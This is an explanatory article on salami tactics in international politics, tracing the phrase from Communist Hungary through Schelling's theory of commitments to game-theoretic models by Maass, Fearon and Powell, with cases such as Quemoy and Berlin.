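# Salami tactics: gaining a forbidden goal in steps too small to provoke a response

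## What are salami tactics, and how do they differ from threats and invasions?

Salami tactics are small, completed steps toward a goal that others would resist, each too minor to be worth undoing. A state may build on one reef and then on another, or a party may push one rival out of a coalition and then the next. The steps add up to a large gain, but no single step seems to the losing side to justify a fight. Political scientists distinguish salami tactics from invasion, which takes the whole objective by force, and from coercion, which obtains it by threats. Most of their work concerns states and territory, though the term comes from Hungarian domestic politics.

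### Hungary and the origin of the phrase

Hungary held a free election in November 1945. The Smallholders' Party, which most of the peasantry supported, won about 56 percent of the vote, and the Communists won 17 percent. By June 1948 the Communists had broken up the Smallholders and absorbed the Social Democrats, leaving themselves no serious rival. The Soviet occupation throughout this period mattered a great deal, but the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi also took pride in the party's method. Rákosi (1952) described it to students at the party's college in *Népi demokráciánk útja* ("The Road of Our People's Democracy").

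"Salami tactics" was the name for how the Communists pared away their opposition day by day. They did not try to ban the Smallholders, a party with an absolute majority. In March 1946 a bloc of left-wing parties brought more than 400,000 demonstrators onto the streets of Budapest, and under that pressure the Smallholders expelled 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, sometimes of one member and sometimes of a small group.

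Elsewhere in the lecture Rákosi said that the Communists gauged the likely reaction before making a demand, and started with small demands where they could, so that their opponents would find it harder to unite. They asked for state supervision of the banks before they asked for the nationalisation of the three largest. In industry they started with state management of the mines, went on to the big engineering works and foundries, and reached full nationalisation in four or five stages over years. They also kept quiet about where the stages led, because talk of a dictatorship of the proletariat would have alarmed their coalition partners. The one exception to this gradual approach was the state security police, which the party took full control of on the day the force was created and never shared.

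Rákosi did not claim in the lecture to have coined the phrase, though he usually gets the credit. In the Hungarian text, he says only that people called the work salami tactics at the time, and the English translation in *Salami and Reparations* matches this. The abridged translation that circulated in the West, Rakosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, has "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", which makes it sound like the party's own invention. The historian Norman Stone has suggested that the phrase came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist politician whose party the new government dissolved in 1947. If Stone is right, the label began as an accusation and Rákosi adopted it. The lecture also makes the process look more deliberate than it was. Its pace followed Soviet policy, which hardened with the Cold War, and the Soviet authorities made some of the cuts themselves. In February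 1947, they arrested the Smallholders' secretary-general, Béla Kovács, when parliament refused to lift his immunity.

The phrase changed meaning over time. In the lecture, it refers to slicing up an opponent. When Time magazine reported Rákosi's account to American readers in April 1952, it explained the phrase as "demanding a little more each day" and gave the banks and the mines as examples. Here the slices were parts of the demand. Strategists adopted a meaning close to Time's. Maass (2021) recounts in *Salami Tactics* that the economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea in the 1960s to the way each superpower intruded on the other's sphere of influence, starting with steps too small to provoke a reaction and gradually enlarging them.

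### Threats, pledges and accomplished facts

Later literature keeps the vocabulary Schelling used for threats. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting an action. A government that warns its neighbour that sending troops across the border will mean war is trying to deter it, and if the warning works, nothing happens. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do, stop or undo something. In November 1990 the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait and authorised the use of force after that date. Iraq could comply only by visibly withdrawing. *Deterrence and Compellence*, a lecture outline by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, distinguishes the two partly by timing, since a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely while a compellent one needs a deadline. It is also hard to know whether deterrence has worked, since the neighbour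 may never have meant to invade.

Some scholars use "coercion" to mean only compellence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser follows Schelling and uses it for both compellent and deterrent threats, reasoning that a deterrent threat also pushes a state into a course it would rather avoid.

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a commitment can make it believable. A commitment is a pledge to respond that the defender would suffer for abandoning. The standard example is the American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. It could not have held off the Soviet army, but no president could have let Soviet troops overrun it and then done nothing. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a pledge believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing the future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The garrison worked largely in the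 first way, since an attack on it would have left Washington little room to stay out.

Every commitment also has a threshold, a level of transgression below which it does not apply. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges NATO members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. If a patrol boat strays into a member's waters for an hour, that is a transgression, but nobody would call it an armed attack. Salami tactics exploit the gap that nearly always exists between what a defender dislikes and what it has promised to fight over.

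In that gap, a challenger can make a limited change without the other side's consent, leaving the other side to accept it or take the first step to reverse it. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact". It is not quite a threat or an invasion. The political scientist Dan Altman, who has collected data on how states take territory from one another, explains the difference with the theft of a wallet. A thief can overpower the owner and take it (brute force), threaten the owner until he hands it over (coercion), or snatch it and leave the owner to decide whether to give chase (a fait accompli).

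The owner's choices differ in the three thefts. An unconscious owner has none. An owner facing a gun still holds the wallet and can refuse, which leaves the thief to decide whether to shoot. An owner whose wallet has been snatched has already lost it and must start any fight to get it back. A state faced with a fait accompli is in a similar position. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" or else stand down. Once the outpost is built and the flag is up, a defender that previously only had to deter now has to compel, which puts it at a disadvantage because it must set a deadline and enforce it.

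An army that sets out to conquer a country must defeat the forces defending it, whereas a fait accompli leaves those forces intact and depends on the defending state's decision not to use them. A successful fait accompli therefore takes little fighting. Faits accomplis also appear to be common. Maass cites Altman's count, which found that states since the First World War have been about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by coercive threat.

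Some faits accomplis are single acts rather than steps in a series. Jackson classifies them by whether they are gradual or decisive and whether they are coercive, and salami tactics are gradual. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, he acted decisively and threatened nobody. The move was still risky, and Nasser probably did not expect the Israeli invasion that followed. Jackson classifies North Korea's small attacks on the South as gradual and coercive because each one is a probe, a small trespass that tests the American commitment to defend South Korea but stays short of the point at which the allies would retaliate.

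### Maass's definition

For decades, scholars used the phrase "salami tactics" loosely and trusted readers to recognise examples. Maass proposed a stricter, four-part definition: the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation.

Salami tactics require a rivalry in which two sides compete over time in some arena, usually a region, and each regards the other's gain as its own loss. The rivalry makes a minor act, such as building a fence or extending a patrol route, a move in a contest, because either side can imagine where it might lead.

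Salami tactics work by fait accompli, an act that confronts the rival with a changed situation. The act need not involve soldiers; Maass counts fortifications and widened patrols along with the occupation of land. It works best where nobody can restore the old situation without a direct military confrontation, because the rival then knows that it would be the one starting any war.

Salami tactics work only if each slice is small enough that the defender would lose more by taking it back than by letting it go. The defender then dislikes the change but rationally chooses not to reverse it. The tactic fails if the challenger misjudges how much the defender values a piece of territory or provokes the defender into showing resolve.

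Salami tactics differ from an ordinary grab in that more grabs may follow. The challenger sees that the first gain may make others possible, and an attentive defender fears this.

Much of what happened in Hungary does not fit Maass's definition. The Smallholders expelled their own deputies because a crowd and an occupying army backed the demand, which makes the expulsions gradual coercion. The Soviet arrest of Kovács is closer to a fait accompli. Maass's definition keeps the gradual steps but excludes demands. This narrower sense is more useful because a defender who receives a demand can still refuse before losing anything.

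If a state seizes one island and wants nothing more, that is a fait accompli and not salami tactics, because the definition depends on what the challenger expects to do next. Maass excludes isolated episodes of expansion on this ground and gives China's reabsorption of Hong Kong and Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh as examples. The Karabakh example is a little odd, since Armenia and Azerbaijan have been rivals by any ordinary measure since the late 1980s, but presumably the point is that Armenia wanted only that one territory. The definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders often learn the challenger's intentions too late. On the day of the seizure, a last slice looks just like a first one, and the challenger has every reason to say that it is the last. Hitler, for example, defended the annexation of Austria as national self-determination.

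A blockade also builds pressure day by day, but it can differ from salami tactics in how it produces a gain. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes into West Berlin, and every week without trains left the city shorter of coal and food. The Soviets stood to gain only if the Western powers gave way, and when an airlift kept the city supplied, they reopened the routes in 1949 having gained little. A blockade of this kind is compellence, although it resembles a fait accompli in leaving the other side to decide whether to shoot its way through. The Soviets would have been using salami tactics if they had moved the sector boundary one street at a time and kept each street.

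An opportunist without a plan can still use salami tactics. Maass requires broad ambitions but not a plan drawn up in advance, since an early success can create openings that nobody foresaw. This seems right, because it makes little difference to the defender whether the next step is planned or opportunistic. Rákosi's tidy account is also a warning of how easily a winner can see a plan in hindsight.

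A campaign that the defender stops at its first step also counts, because this definition treats salami tactics as a policy, not an outcome. Including such campaigns is sensible, since counting only finished ones would make the tactic look unbeatable. But it also makes some cases hard to classify. A thwarted campaign and a seizure by a challenger who wanted nothing more can both appear in the record as a single grab, and only evidence about the challenger's intentions can distinguish them.

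### The quarrel over "gray zone"

Officials and journalists often call such behaviour "gray zone" activity, a broader term for hostile or revisionist action kept below the level that would normally bring a military response. An article in Military Strategy Magazine places that level, for the Western allies, below both the threshold for invoking NATO's Article 5 and the level of violence that would prompt a UN Security Council resolution.

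Critics say the term "gray zone" is too broad. Maass grants that it and the related term "hybrid warfare" rightly draw attention to aggressors who rely on means short of war, but finds such broad categories poorly suited to precise policy guidance. Military Strategy Magazine is harsher, describing a culture in which writers repeat these labels out of habit, with little strategic analysis.

Those who use the term can answer that it filled a gap in the older theory. Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, recalls that crisis diplomacy, war planning and force design did little to address many of the situations that worried officials there. The classic books on coercion did not help much either, because they mentioned the fait accompli mostly in passing. Jackson thinks the new term may have caught on because policymakers were concerned about something that scholars had barely categorised.

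That is a good reason to use the term as a warning, but a weak reason to use it as a guide to action. The gray zone can include a forged news story, a cyberattack and an airstrip on a disputed reef, and a government cannot respond to all three in the same way. The airstrip creates a new position for the defender to accept or reverse, and aircraft can begin to use it while the defender is still deciding. The forged story may do lasting harm, but it creates no such position.

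## How does Schelling explain the wearing away of a commitment?

Schelling first stated the argument in a single sentence of *An Essay on Bargaining*, which appeared in the American Economic Review in June 1956 and was reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960). Suppose someone wants to do something that another party has threatened to punish. If that person can divide the act into parts, but the retaliation "comes only in the large economy size", a series of small steps may never supply the one dramatic event that would trigger it.

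### A punishment too large to use

The joke about supermarket packaging was topical. In 1954 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had introduced the policy of "massive retaliation", which threatened a huge nuclear response to deter attacks around the world. Schelling uses massive retaliation against small encroachments as an example of a threat that nobody wants to carry out, before the offence or after it. Another is a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents of pay. Such threats can still work, and one that works never has to be carried out. But the other side has to believe them, and that becomes less likely the more the punishment exceeds the offence, just as few drivers would expect to go to prison for overstaying at a parking meter.

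Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender values a territory at 100 and would lose 30 by carrying out its threat. It would respond to a seizure of the whole territory. But if the challenger takes the territory in ten slices worth 10 each, and the defender judges each slice by itself, the defender never has a reason to respond, and it loses 100 to avoid losing 30. A defender that looked ahead would count the later slices too, and Schelling does not explain in his sentence why it would fail to do so.

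Schelling points out that once the forbidden act has happened, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only hurt both sides. If the defender defined its limit loosely, both sides then have an interest in finding that nobody has crossed it. A challenger who foresees this can discount the threat from the start, so he wanted threats to leave as little as possible to later judgment.

### The child at the water's edge

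*The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), gives a fuller account and uses the name "salami tactics". It starts with a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, which is not yet "in". If the parent allows this, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about at the same depth. While the parent considers whether wading is different, he goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out because he keeps coming back. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

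The rule did not settle whether feet counted, and each new position resembled one the parent had just allowed. But the story leaves out the oversized punishment of the 1956 essay. A parent has plenty of small punishments and can also pick the child up. The child gets his way because the rule is vague and the parent is slow. So the story describes a second way of wearing down a commitment, which can work even against a defender who has a proportionate response.

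Commitments between states are also vague, sometimes on purpose. When Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, they kept Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland coast. The United States had pledged to defend Formosa. President Eisenhower and Dulles announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it seemed to be part of an attack on Formosa itself. They avoided a flat promise to fight for Quemoy, but they also gave the Communists reason to think that some attacks might go unanswered.

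A government cannot foresee every case, even when it wants its commitment to be exact. Schelling compares commitments to statutes and contracts, which leave areas of doubt however carefully lawyers draft them. People who guard their rights jealously still overlook small violations, because going to court costs more than the violation does. Similarly, no country will start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Schelling also gives the example of the Autobahn, the motorway that carried Western traffic across East Germany to Berlin. An East German official who held up a convoy might really not have received his orders, and a vehicle blocking the lane might really have broken down.

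Usually nobody can say exactly where a commitment's threshold lies. A challenger can find out by probing, for example by stopping a convoy or flying an aircraft over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident or blames a subordinate, which gives the defender a reason not to hit back and spares the challenger from backing down in public. *Salami Tactics* adds a version in which "private citizens" seize control of a place and their government denies involvement.

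If nobody objects, the challenger carries on or does more. Schelling borrows the language of property to describe this. People who cross a field unchallenged for years may acquire a right of way, and squatters whom nobody removes may acquire a claim to the house. An unopposed trespass likewise sets a precedent and raises the threshold for a response. The defender now has to explain why it objects to something it tolerated before.

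The last element is gradation. Where no sharp line separates a minor transgression from a major affront, the challenger can start below the threshold for a response and increase the intrusion by degrees. Small violations of a truce become larger ones. The defender may see this happening and still have no obvious point at which to act, because each violation is about as serious as the one before.

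### The last clear chance

Schelling borrows a doctrine from accident law to explain why the defender does not simply take back the slice a challenger has gained. Before a collision, there may be a time when only one party can still prevent it. The law holds the party with this "last clear chance" responsible. In a confrontation that both sides dread, the advantage therefore often goes to the side that sets up the situation it wants and leaves the other to decide whether to collide.

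Schelling retells a story in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When somebody pointed out that this was true for him too, Khrushchev agreed, but answered that the West would be the side that had to cross a border, since Berlin lay inside East Germany. Even if both sides feared war equally, the side that had to move first would give way.

A completed slice reverses these positions. The challenger can now sit still, while the defender, who before had only to deter an advance, must compel a retreat. The defender has to set a deadline and also decide how far back the challenger must go. Schelling observes that "stop where you are" is a clear demand, but "go back" raises the question of how far. After ten slices, the defender must pick one of ten earlier positions to demand. The small differences between them, which made each step hard to resist,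 now make any choice look arbitrary.

The challenger also has to believe that if it retreats a mile, the defender won't demand a second. And it has to retreat in public. If it had never built an outpost, it could say that it never meant to, but dismantling one under threat is plainly giving in. This makes the challenger more reluctant to comply, so the defender needs a stronger threat to recover a place than it would have needed to protect it.

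The same difficulties make small steps attractive to the challenger, since using threats to drive a defender off its ground is also compellence. Schelling imagines a driver whose way is blocked by another car. He could race toward it too fast to stop, and hope that its owner sees him and can start the engine in time. Instead he rolls up slowly and nudges the bumper, breaking a light or two. If the owner gives way, he keeps pushing. If not, he can stop without losing much and blame an impetuous chauffeur.

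The legal analogy is imperfect because a challenger can usually abandon an outpost, whereas a car going too fast to stop cannot turn aside. The defender is therefore not strictly the only one who can still prevent a collision. It bears the whole burden only if it believes that the challenger will not leave, perhaps because the challenger would lose too much prestige. Schelling recognises this problem in coercive campaigns generally, where a way out is useful to a side that has misjudged its opponent but an embarrassment if the opponent knows about it.

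A challenger can convincingly disown a probe only if it is ready to end it, but it can hold a slice only if it seems determined to stay. Schelling does not discuss this conflict, though the sequence he describes largely avoids it. The challenger first sends a patrol that it can call a mistake, and commits itself visibly only after no one has responded to the patrol.

### The argument premise by premise

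Schelling argued that a challenger can gain in steps what it could not have seized all at once. He never set the argument out formally, but it needs roughly five premises.

1. A response would cost the defender more than any single step does. This is false if the defender has small responses as well as large ones. A donor government, in one of Schelling's examples, can answer each small misuse of its money with a small cut in aid. Retaliation between rival states need not be military either, as *Salami Tactics* points out in criticising models that offer the defender only war or acquiescence. The premise also fails if yielding would cost the defender more than the slice itself. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then fighting for Texas. The Soviets could fairly complain that the Americans had as good as promised them Texas. A defender that reasons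 this way may fight for a place it does not much want in order to protect others. It cannot do so everywhere, though, and Schelling warns that a solemn pledge for every small piece of the world would cheapen all of them.

2. The goal divides into steps that differ only in degree. Many goals do not. A union cannot convincingly swear to hold out for an odd figure such as $2.07¼ an hour, because a slightly lower figure would look much the same, but it can hold out for a principle such as profit sharing. Nuclear weapons are Schelling's most important case. A country at war cannot edge its way into using them, since even the smallest is unmistakably a nuclear weapon, and he expected the limit to lose most of its force once anybody broke it. Frontiers and coastlines can provide similar breaks in a contest over territory. Of the five premises this one probably matters most, because a challenger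 gains little from vagueness or precedent where the next step crosses a line that everybody can see.

3. The commitment has an unclear threshold, and the defender will read it leniently. The Berlin Wall fits this well. The Western powers had a sharply defined commitment to West Berlin, which their troops occupied, and a vague one to the city as a whole. When the wall went up in 1961, they chose the reading that did not oblige them to knock it down, as the Soviets had probably expected. But uncertainty about a commitment can also deter. If a defender has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not, a challenger cannot tell which small step will bring the blow, and loopholes look less inviting. Merely announcing that one might respond does less good. In Schelling's earlier book, an aggressor who takes "moderate bites" can guess that a defender with a free choice would rather do nothing.

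4. Each step that the defender lets pass makes the next one easier. Sometimes the reverse happens, because the defender has been keeping count. Schelling says outright that salami tactics do not always work, and cites the Soviet build-up in Cuba and perhaps the start of the Korean War as misjudgments of how much the United States would tolerate. Precedents also have a limited reach. The West lost some credit by accepting the wall, in Schelling's view, but the Soviets did not go on to take West Berlin street by street. The area was so small, and its boundary so plain, that the garrison could not have ignored even a minor encroachment. A precedent seems to carry a challenger along a scale and then to lose its force at a clear boundary.

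5. Once a step is complete, the defender can reverse it only by starting a confrontation that it wants to avoid. It may find some way to make the challenger move next, as the United States did in 1962 when it placed its navy between Soviet ships and Cuba. Or it may simply be willing to fight. Since 1945 the fait accompli has become the most common way for states to attempt to take territory, according to US Army War College Press' *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, even though it frequently leads to armed conflict. That is awkward for anyone who takes Schelling to mean that small seizures go unanswered. It is less awkward for the premise itself, since a skirmish can leave the seizure in place, and some of these grabs were presumably too large to count as slices.

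### What happened at Quemoy

Quemoy met many of the argument's conditions. The American commitment had a deliberate loophole, and Washington had little desire to take risks for the island. Schelling suspected that Washington would have preferred the Communists to have captured Quemoy in 1949. In a footnote he suggests that almost everyone in America would have been relieved in the late 1950s if an earthquake had sunk it. Yet the Communists did not take it in the crisis of 1955 or in the more serious one of 1958.

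One reason was that Chiang moved a large part of his best army onto the island, where it could not easily have withdrawn under fire. If the Communists attacked, those troops would have to fight, and the United States would have to rescue them or watch its ally suffer a disaster. Chiang had in effect closed the loophole that Eisenhower and Dulles had left open, so the Communists now had the last clear chance to avoid a clash.

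The loophole was also harder to use than it looked. Washington might have tolerated an attack that was clearly going to stop at Quemoy, but the Communists would have had to make that limit visible in the attack itself. That is difficult for any challenger with larger ambitions, and the Communists openly claimed Formosa as well. An assault that looked like the first of several might have brought the response that Washington had pledged for an attack on Formosa.

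According to *The Art of Commitment*, greater Chinese pressure on Quemoy always strengthened American determination, whereas the child wore down the parent's rule. Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not let itself be forced out. Schelling thought that the Communists knew pressure had this effect and rather enjoyed it. From 1958 they kept up enough military pressure to prevent a graceful American withdrawal, which embarrassed Washington and aggravated its differences with Chiang. If Schelling was right, they were not trying to wear the commitment away.

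Schelling offered another explanation in 1960: the Communists may have held back over Quemoy because neither side fully understood how small wars grow, even if they believed the Americans would do everything possible to keep the war small and meant to do the same. This uncertainty differs from doubt about whether the defender wants to fight. A challenger can exploit a defender's reluctance, but it cannot count on that reluctance to keep a war small once shooting has started.

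None of these explanations is certain, since a state that refrains from attacking need not say why, and the Communists may not have wanted the island enough to make even a modest sacrifice for it. When *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966, they were still saying that they would take Quemoy when they chose.

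## Can it be rational to accept every step and lose everything?

Schelling left open whether a defender that foresaw the later slices would also give way. Political scientists and economists have since studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, each side is rational in the narrow sense that it picks whatever it expects to leave it best off. In several, the defender still accepts the steps. In one, it accepts them until it has nothing left, even though it knows all along what the challenger is doing.

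### A defender in doubt

The simplest model is in the appendix to *Salami Tactics*. A challenger carries out a fait accompli, and the defender then either accepts the loss or retaliates, by war or by something milder such as sanctions. Retaliation has a cost and may not work. If it works, it restores what the challenger has just taken and also prevents future predation, the further losses that the defender expects if it accepts this one. The defender should accept the slice when

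r > v(i + x)

where r is the cost of retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation reverses the seizure, i is the present loss and x is the expected future predation. The right-hand side is what the defender can expect to save by retaliating. Hurting the challenger does not appear in it, so a punishment that leaves the seizure in place gains the defender nothing.

Suppose that retaliation costs 6 and has an even chance of working, and that the disputed territory is worth 20. If the challenger takes it all at once, the defender fights, because fighting saves 10 on average and costs only 6. Now suppose that the challenger takes ten slices worth 2 each. Fighting for the first slice alone would save only 1 on average, so the decision depends on what the defender thinks will follow. Assume that either all nine remaining slices follow or none do, and let q be the chance that they follow. The expected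 future loss without retaliation is then 18q, so the defender should fight only if 0.5(2 + 18q) is more than 6, which requires q to be above 10/18, or about 56 percent.

The same sum gives a different answer at each later slice:

| Slice | Value of this slice and all later ones | Confidence needed to fight, if earlier slices are gone for good | Confidence needed, if fighting could also win them back |
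|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 18 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 14 | 83% | 33% |
| 5 | 12 | 100% | 20% |
| 6 | 10 | too little left to fight for | any chance at all |

The required confidence in the third column rises because less remains to save at each slice. At the fifth slice, an even chance of saving 12 is worth 6, which is exactly what the defender would lose by resisting, so it only breaks even if it is certain that the challenger intends to take everything. From the sixth slice on, it should let the rest go even with that certainty.

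The last column shows how much the defender's choice depends on whether lost ground can be recovered. If one successful response could restore everything, delay would strengthen the case for fighting, and the defender would fight over a seventh slice even if it were sure to be the last. Real cases probably fall between the two columns. Schelling's point that a challenger finds it humiliating to dismantle an outpost under threat suggests that old slices are harder to recover than new ones, but not that they can never be recovered.

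The assumption that all or none of the slices follow is harder to justify. A defender that believed it would know at the second slice that the rest were coming, and would fight then. The table makes sense only if the defender considers afresh at each slice whether the challenger will stop there. It may be more natural to suppose that the defender thinks every total from one slice to ten equally likely. At the first slice it then expects to lose another 9 on average, so fighting would save 5.5, which is less than 6, and it accepts. At the second slice it knows that the challenger wants more than one, but fewer slices are left to lose, so the expected saving falls to 5. The saving falls by another 0.5 with each further slice. This defender revises its beliefs correctly at each step and still loses all 20, although it would have fought if the challenger had tried to take them all at once.

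In Maass's model, salami tactics are most attractive to a challenger when retaliation would hurt the defender a lot and probably not reverse the seizure, when the seizure takes few resources, when the defender has little fear of future predation, and when the challenger expects further gains. The model realistically allows the two sides to have different expectations. A challenger does best when it expects to take much more and the defender expects it to stop.

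Maass combines the two sides' calculations into a single inequality, r > v(c + x_R − x_S), where c is the cost of the seizure and x_R and x_S are the future predation that the defender and the challenger expect. Any successful campaign must satisfy this inequality, but satisfying it does not guarantee success, because it leaves out the size of the present slice. In the example above, if a seizure costs 1 and neither side expects another, the inequality holds (6 is more than 0.5) even for a grab of all 20, which the defender would fight over. The defender's own inequality is therefore the better guide.

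A challenger may also go ahead when it expects retaliation, but only if (1 − v)(i + x_S) is greater than c + u, where u is the punishment it will suffer. If reversal is unlikely enough, a prize can be worth the sanctions.

### A defender that knows everything

A defender that was certain the challenger would take all ten slices would fight over the first, so the challenger's success in this example depends on the defender's doubt. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) found that salami tactics can work even without such doubt.

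Two states divide a territory between them. In each period the challenger sets a new division by fait accompli, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. War is a costly lottery in which the winner takes the whole territory for good. The challenger's chance of winning, p(x), depends on x, the share it held in the previous period, because it needs one period to turn new territory into military strength. By accepting, the defender therefore loses some land now and is less likely to win any later war. Both sides know all of this, including each other's costs of war.

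Both also care somewhat less about the future than about the present, by an amount set by a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit now, and holding the whole territory for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

The challenger takes as much as it can without provoking a war. For a defender that values land in simple proportion to its amount, and for which war costs c, Fearon's equation (2) becomes

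(1 − p(x(t−1))) / (1 − δ) − c = (1 − x(t)) + δ[(1 − p(x(t))) / (1 − δ) − c]

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of accepting the new division, holding what is left in peace for one period, and then being free to fight from a weaker position. The challenger picks the division that makes the two sides equal.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, so p(x) = x. The solution is then x(t) = x(t−1) + c(1 − δ)². With a discount factor of 0.9 and a war cost of 2, the challenger gains 2 percent of the territory in every period.

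Putting off a war for one period spares the defender a tenth of the harm it would suffer from fighting, or 0.2. If it gives up a slice of size s to do so, it loses that slice for ever, a loss with a present value of 10s. Delay is worthwhile as long as 10s is no more than 0.2, so the largest slice the defender will accept is 0.02.

Suppose the defender starts with half the territory. War is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it, so it would fight if the challenger took 3 percent of the territory. But the challenger takes only 2 percent, and in the next period the same reasoning applies to the 48 percent that remains. After 15 steps the defender holds only a fifth of the territory, and war is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0. In Fearon's formula, the challenger keeps taking slices of the same size after this point. It no longer needs to, because a defender that can expect nothing from war does no worse by surrendering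 the remaining fifth at once. Fearon describes a state in this position as preferring to "go out of business" quietly.

The defender can be rational to accept every step. Suppose it surrenders the last fifth of the territory in the sixteenth period. The land it held along the way, discounted for time, is then worth exactly 3, the same as a war at the beginning. A lasting peace in which it kept half the territory would have been worth 5, but it never had that choice because the challenger could not commit to stopping. The defender ends up 2 worse off than under that peace, which is the same amount it would have lost by going to war, and the challenger in effect gains that amount gradually.

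Because the land is also a source of power, the defender resists each step more strongly but loses more in the end. If territory had no effect on the military odds, the challenger in this example would take 20 percent at once and then stop, because the loss would not weaken the defender's position in a war. When territory does affect the odds, the challenger needs ten steps to gain the same 20 percent, and then keeps taking more. Greater patience also makes the steps smaller without preventing the total loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, each slice shrinks to 0.02 percent of the territory, but the defender still eventually loses everything.

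Two features of the model favour the challenger. The defender must either accept each seizure or fight a war for its existence, so it can never answer a small seizure with a small reprisal. The challenger is also the only side that can propose a division. Fearon acknowledges that when the odds equal the territorial shares, the side that makes the offers has all the bargaining power, and that other procedures could lead to almost any outcome.

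The prediction that weak states give in without fighting is also wrong in some well-known cases. In 1939, Finland fought the Soviet Union and Poland fought Germany, both against very long odds. Fearon suggests that such states may be protecting a reputation or hoping for rescue, or that their leaders have different incentives from their citizens.

### When the slicing stops, and when it leads to war

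Whether the defender loses everything depends on how much a piece of territory changes the odds in a war. Fearon uses the term "defense dominance" for conditions in which territory changes the odds only slightly, as when a small army behind good fortifications can hold off a large one.

In the example above, each additional tenth of the territory raised the challenger's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If it adds only 2 points, and the two sides still start with equal shares and equal chances, the challenger's first slice is larger, about 7 percent of the territory, because losing it weakens the defender only slightly. But the slices soon shrink, and the challenger's share levels off at three-quarters. The defender then still has a 45 percent chance of winning a war. War is worth as much to it as keeping its remaining quarter forever, so it would fight rather than give up any more.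 The defender becomes more willing to fight as it gives up territory because its holdings fall faster than its strength.

"Offense dominance" is the opposite condition, in which a little more territory greatly changes the odds of winning a war. If another tenth of the territory adds 20 points to the chance of winning, the first slice is only about 1 percent of the territory, but the slices grow and the defender is heading for elimination. The starting position matters more here. If the challenger had begun with less than three-tenths of the territory, it would have had to make one concession after another to the defender, even though it made all the proposals. Fearon shows that much of this pattern holds under other bargaining procedures, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction and both sides can always choose war.

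In the argument so far, nobody fights because the challenger can always find a slice small enough to avoid a war. War becomes possible when a small piece of land brings a sudden jump in military power. In Fearon's example, a river separates two states, and whichever side crosses it can quickly conquer the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state holds its own bank and half the territory, that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, and that the challenger is somewhat better armed and has a 60 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 5.5 to the challenger, while keeping its half permanently is worth 5, so it prefers war to the current division. War is worth 3.5 to the defender. Any permanent division that gave the challenger between 55 and 65 percent would leave both better off than fighting. But such a division would put the challenger across the river, where it could take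 the rest at will, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The defender therefore refuses to give up anything, and they fight.

A jump in power can cause a war only if the challenger also prefers fighting to leaving things as they are. The same is true when the territory cannot be divided into small pieces. If the smallest piece that the challenger in the main example could take were a twentieth of the territory, the defender would fight for it. Starting a war at even odds would leave the challenger worse off, so it would take nothing and the division would not change. This supports Schelling's view that islands, rivers and other natural breaks help a defender, though a break can lead to war if one side is already strong enough to prefer war.

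The peaceful path in Fearon's result also depends on both states discounting the future at the same rate, as the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux pointed out (cited in *Salami Tactics*).

### Waiting to learn what the challenger wants

Governments rarely know as much as Fearon's defender does. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, had Britain in the 1930s in mind when he modelled a state that is losing power to a rising rival and does not know how much the rival wants. The declining state would rather meet the rival's demands than fight if the rival's aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, it would rather fight soon, before it gets weaker. Standing firm early therefore lets it fight at its strongest but risks a war it did not need.

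To see how this can favour a concession, suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender would lose 10 from a war now, 1 from a concession, and 14 from a war after the concession. If it concedes, and fights only if the rival demands more, its expected loss is 1 + 14q, where q is the chance that the rival's aims are unlimited. This is less than 10 as long as q is below about 64 percent, so the defender could sensibly concede even if it thought war more likely than not.

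Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions. Unlike the defender in Maass's model, it gets something in return for each one, because it sees whether the rival is satisfied. Another demand soon after the last suggests that the rival is not. But if the declining state weakens quickly while it waits, the information may come too late to be useful.

A defender may also hold back because it has other rivals to deter. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman argues that a state that uses up its forces in one contest has fewer left to deter the next challenger, and that this sometimes matters more than the reputation it earns by fighting. He says the usual view, that giving in to one rival encourages the rest, overlooks this loss of forces.

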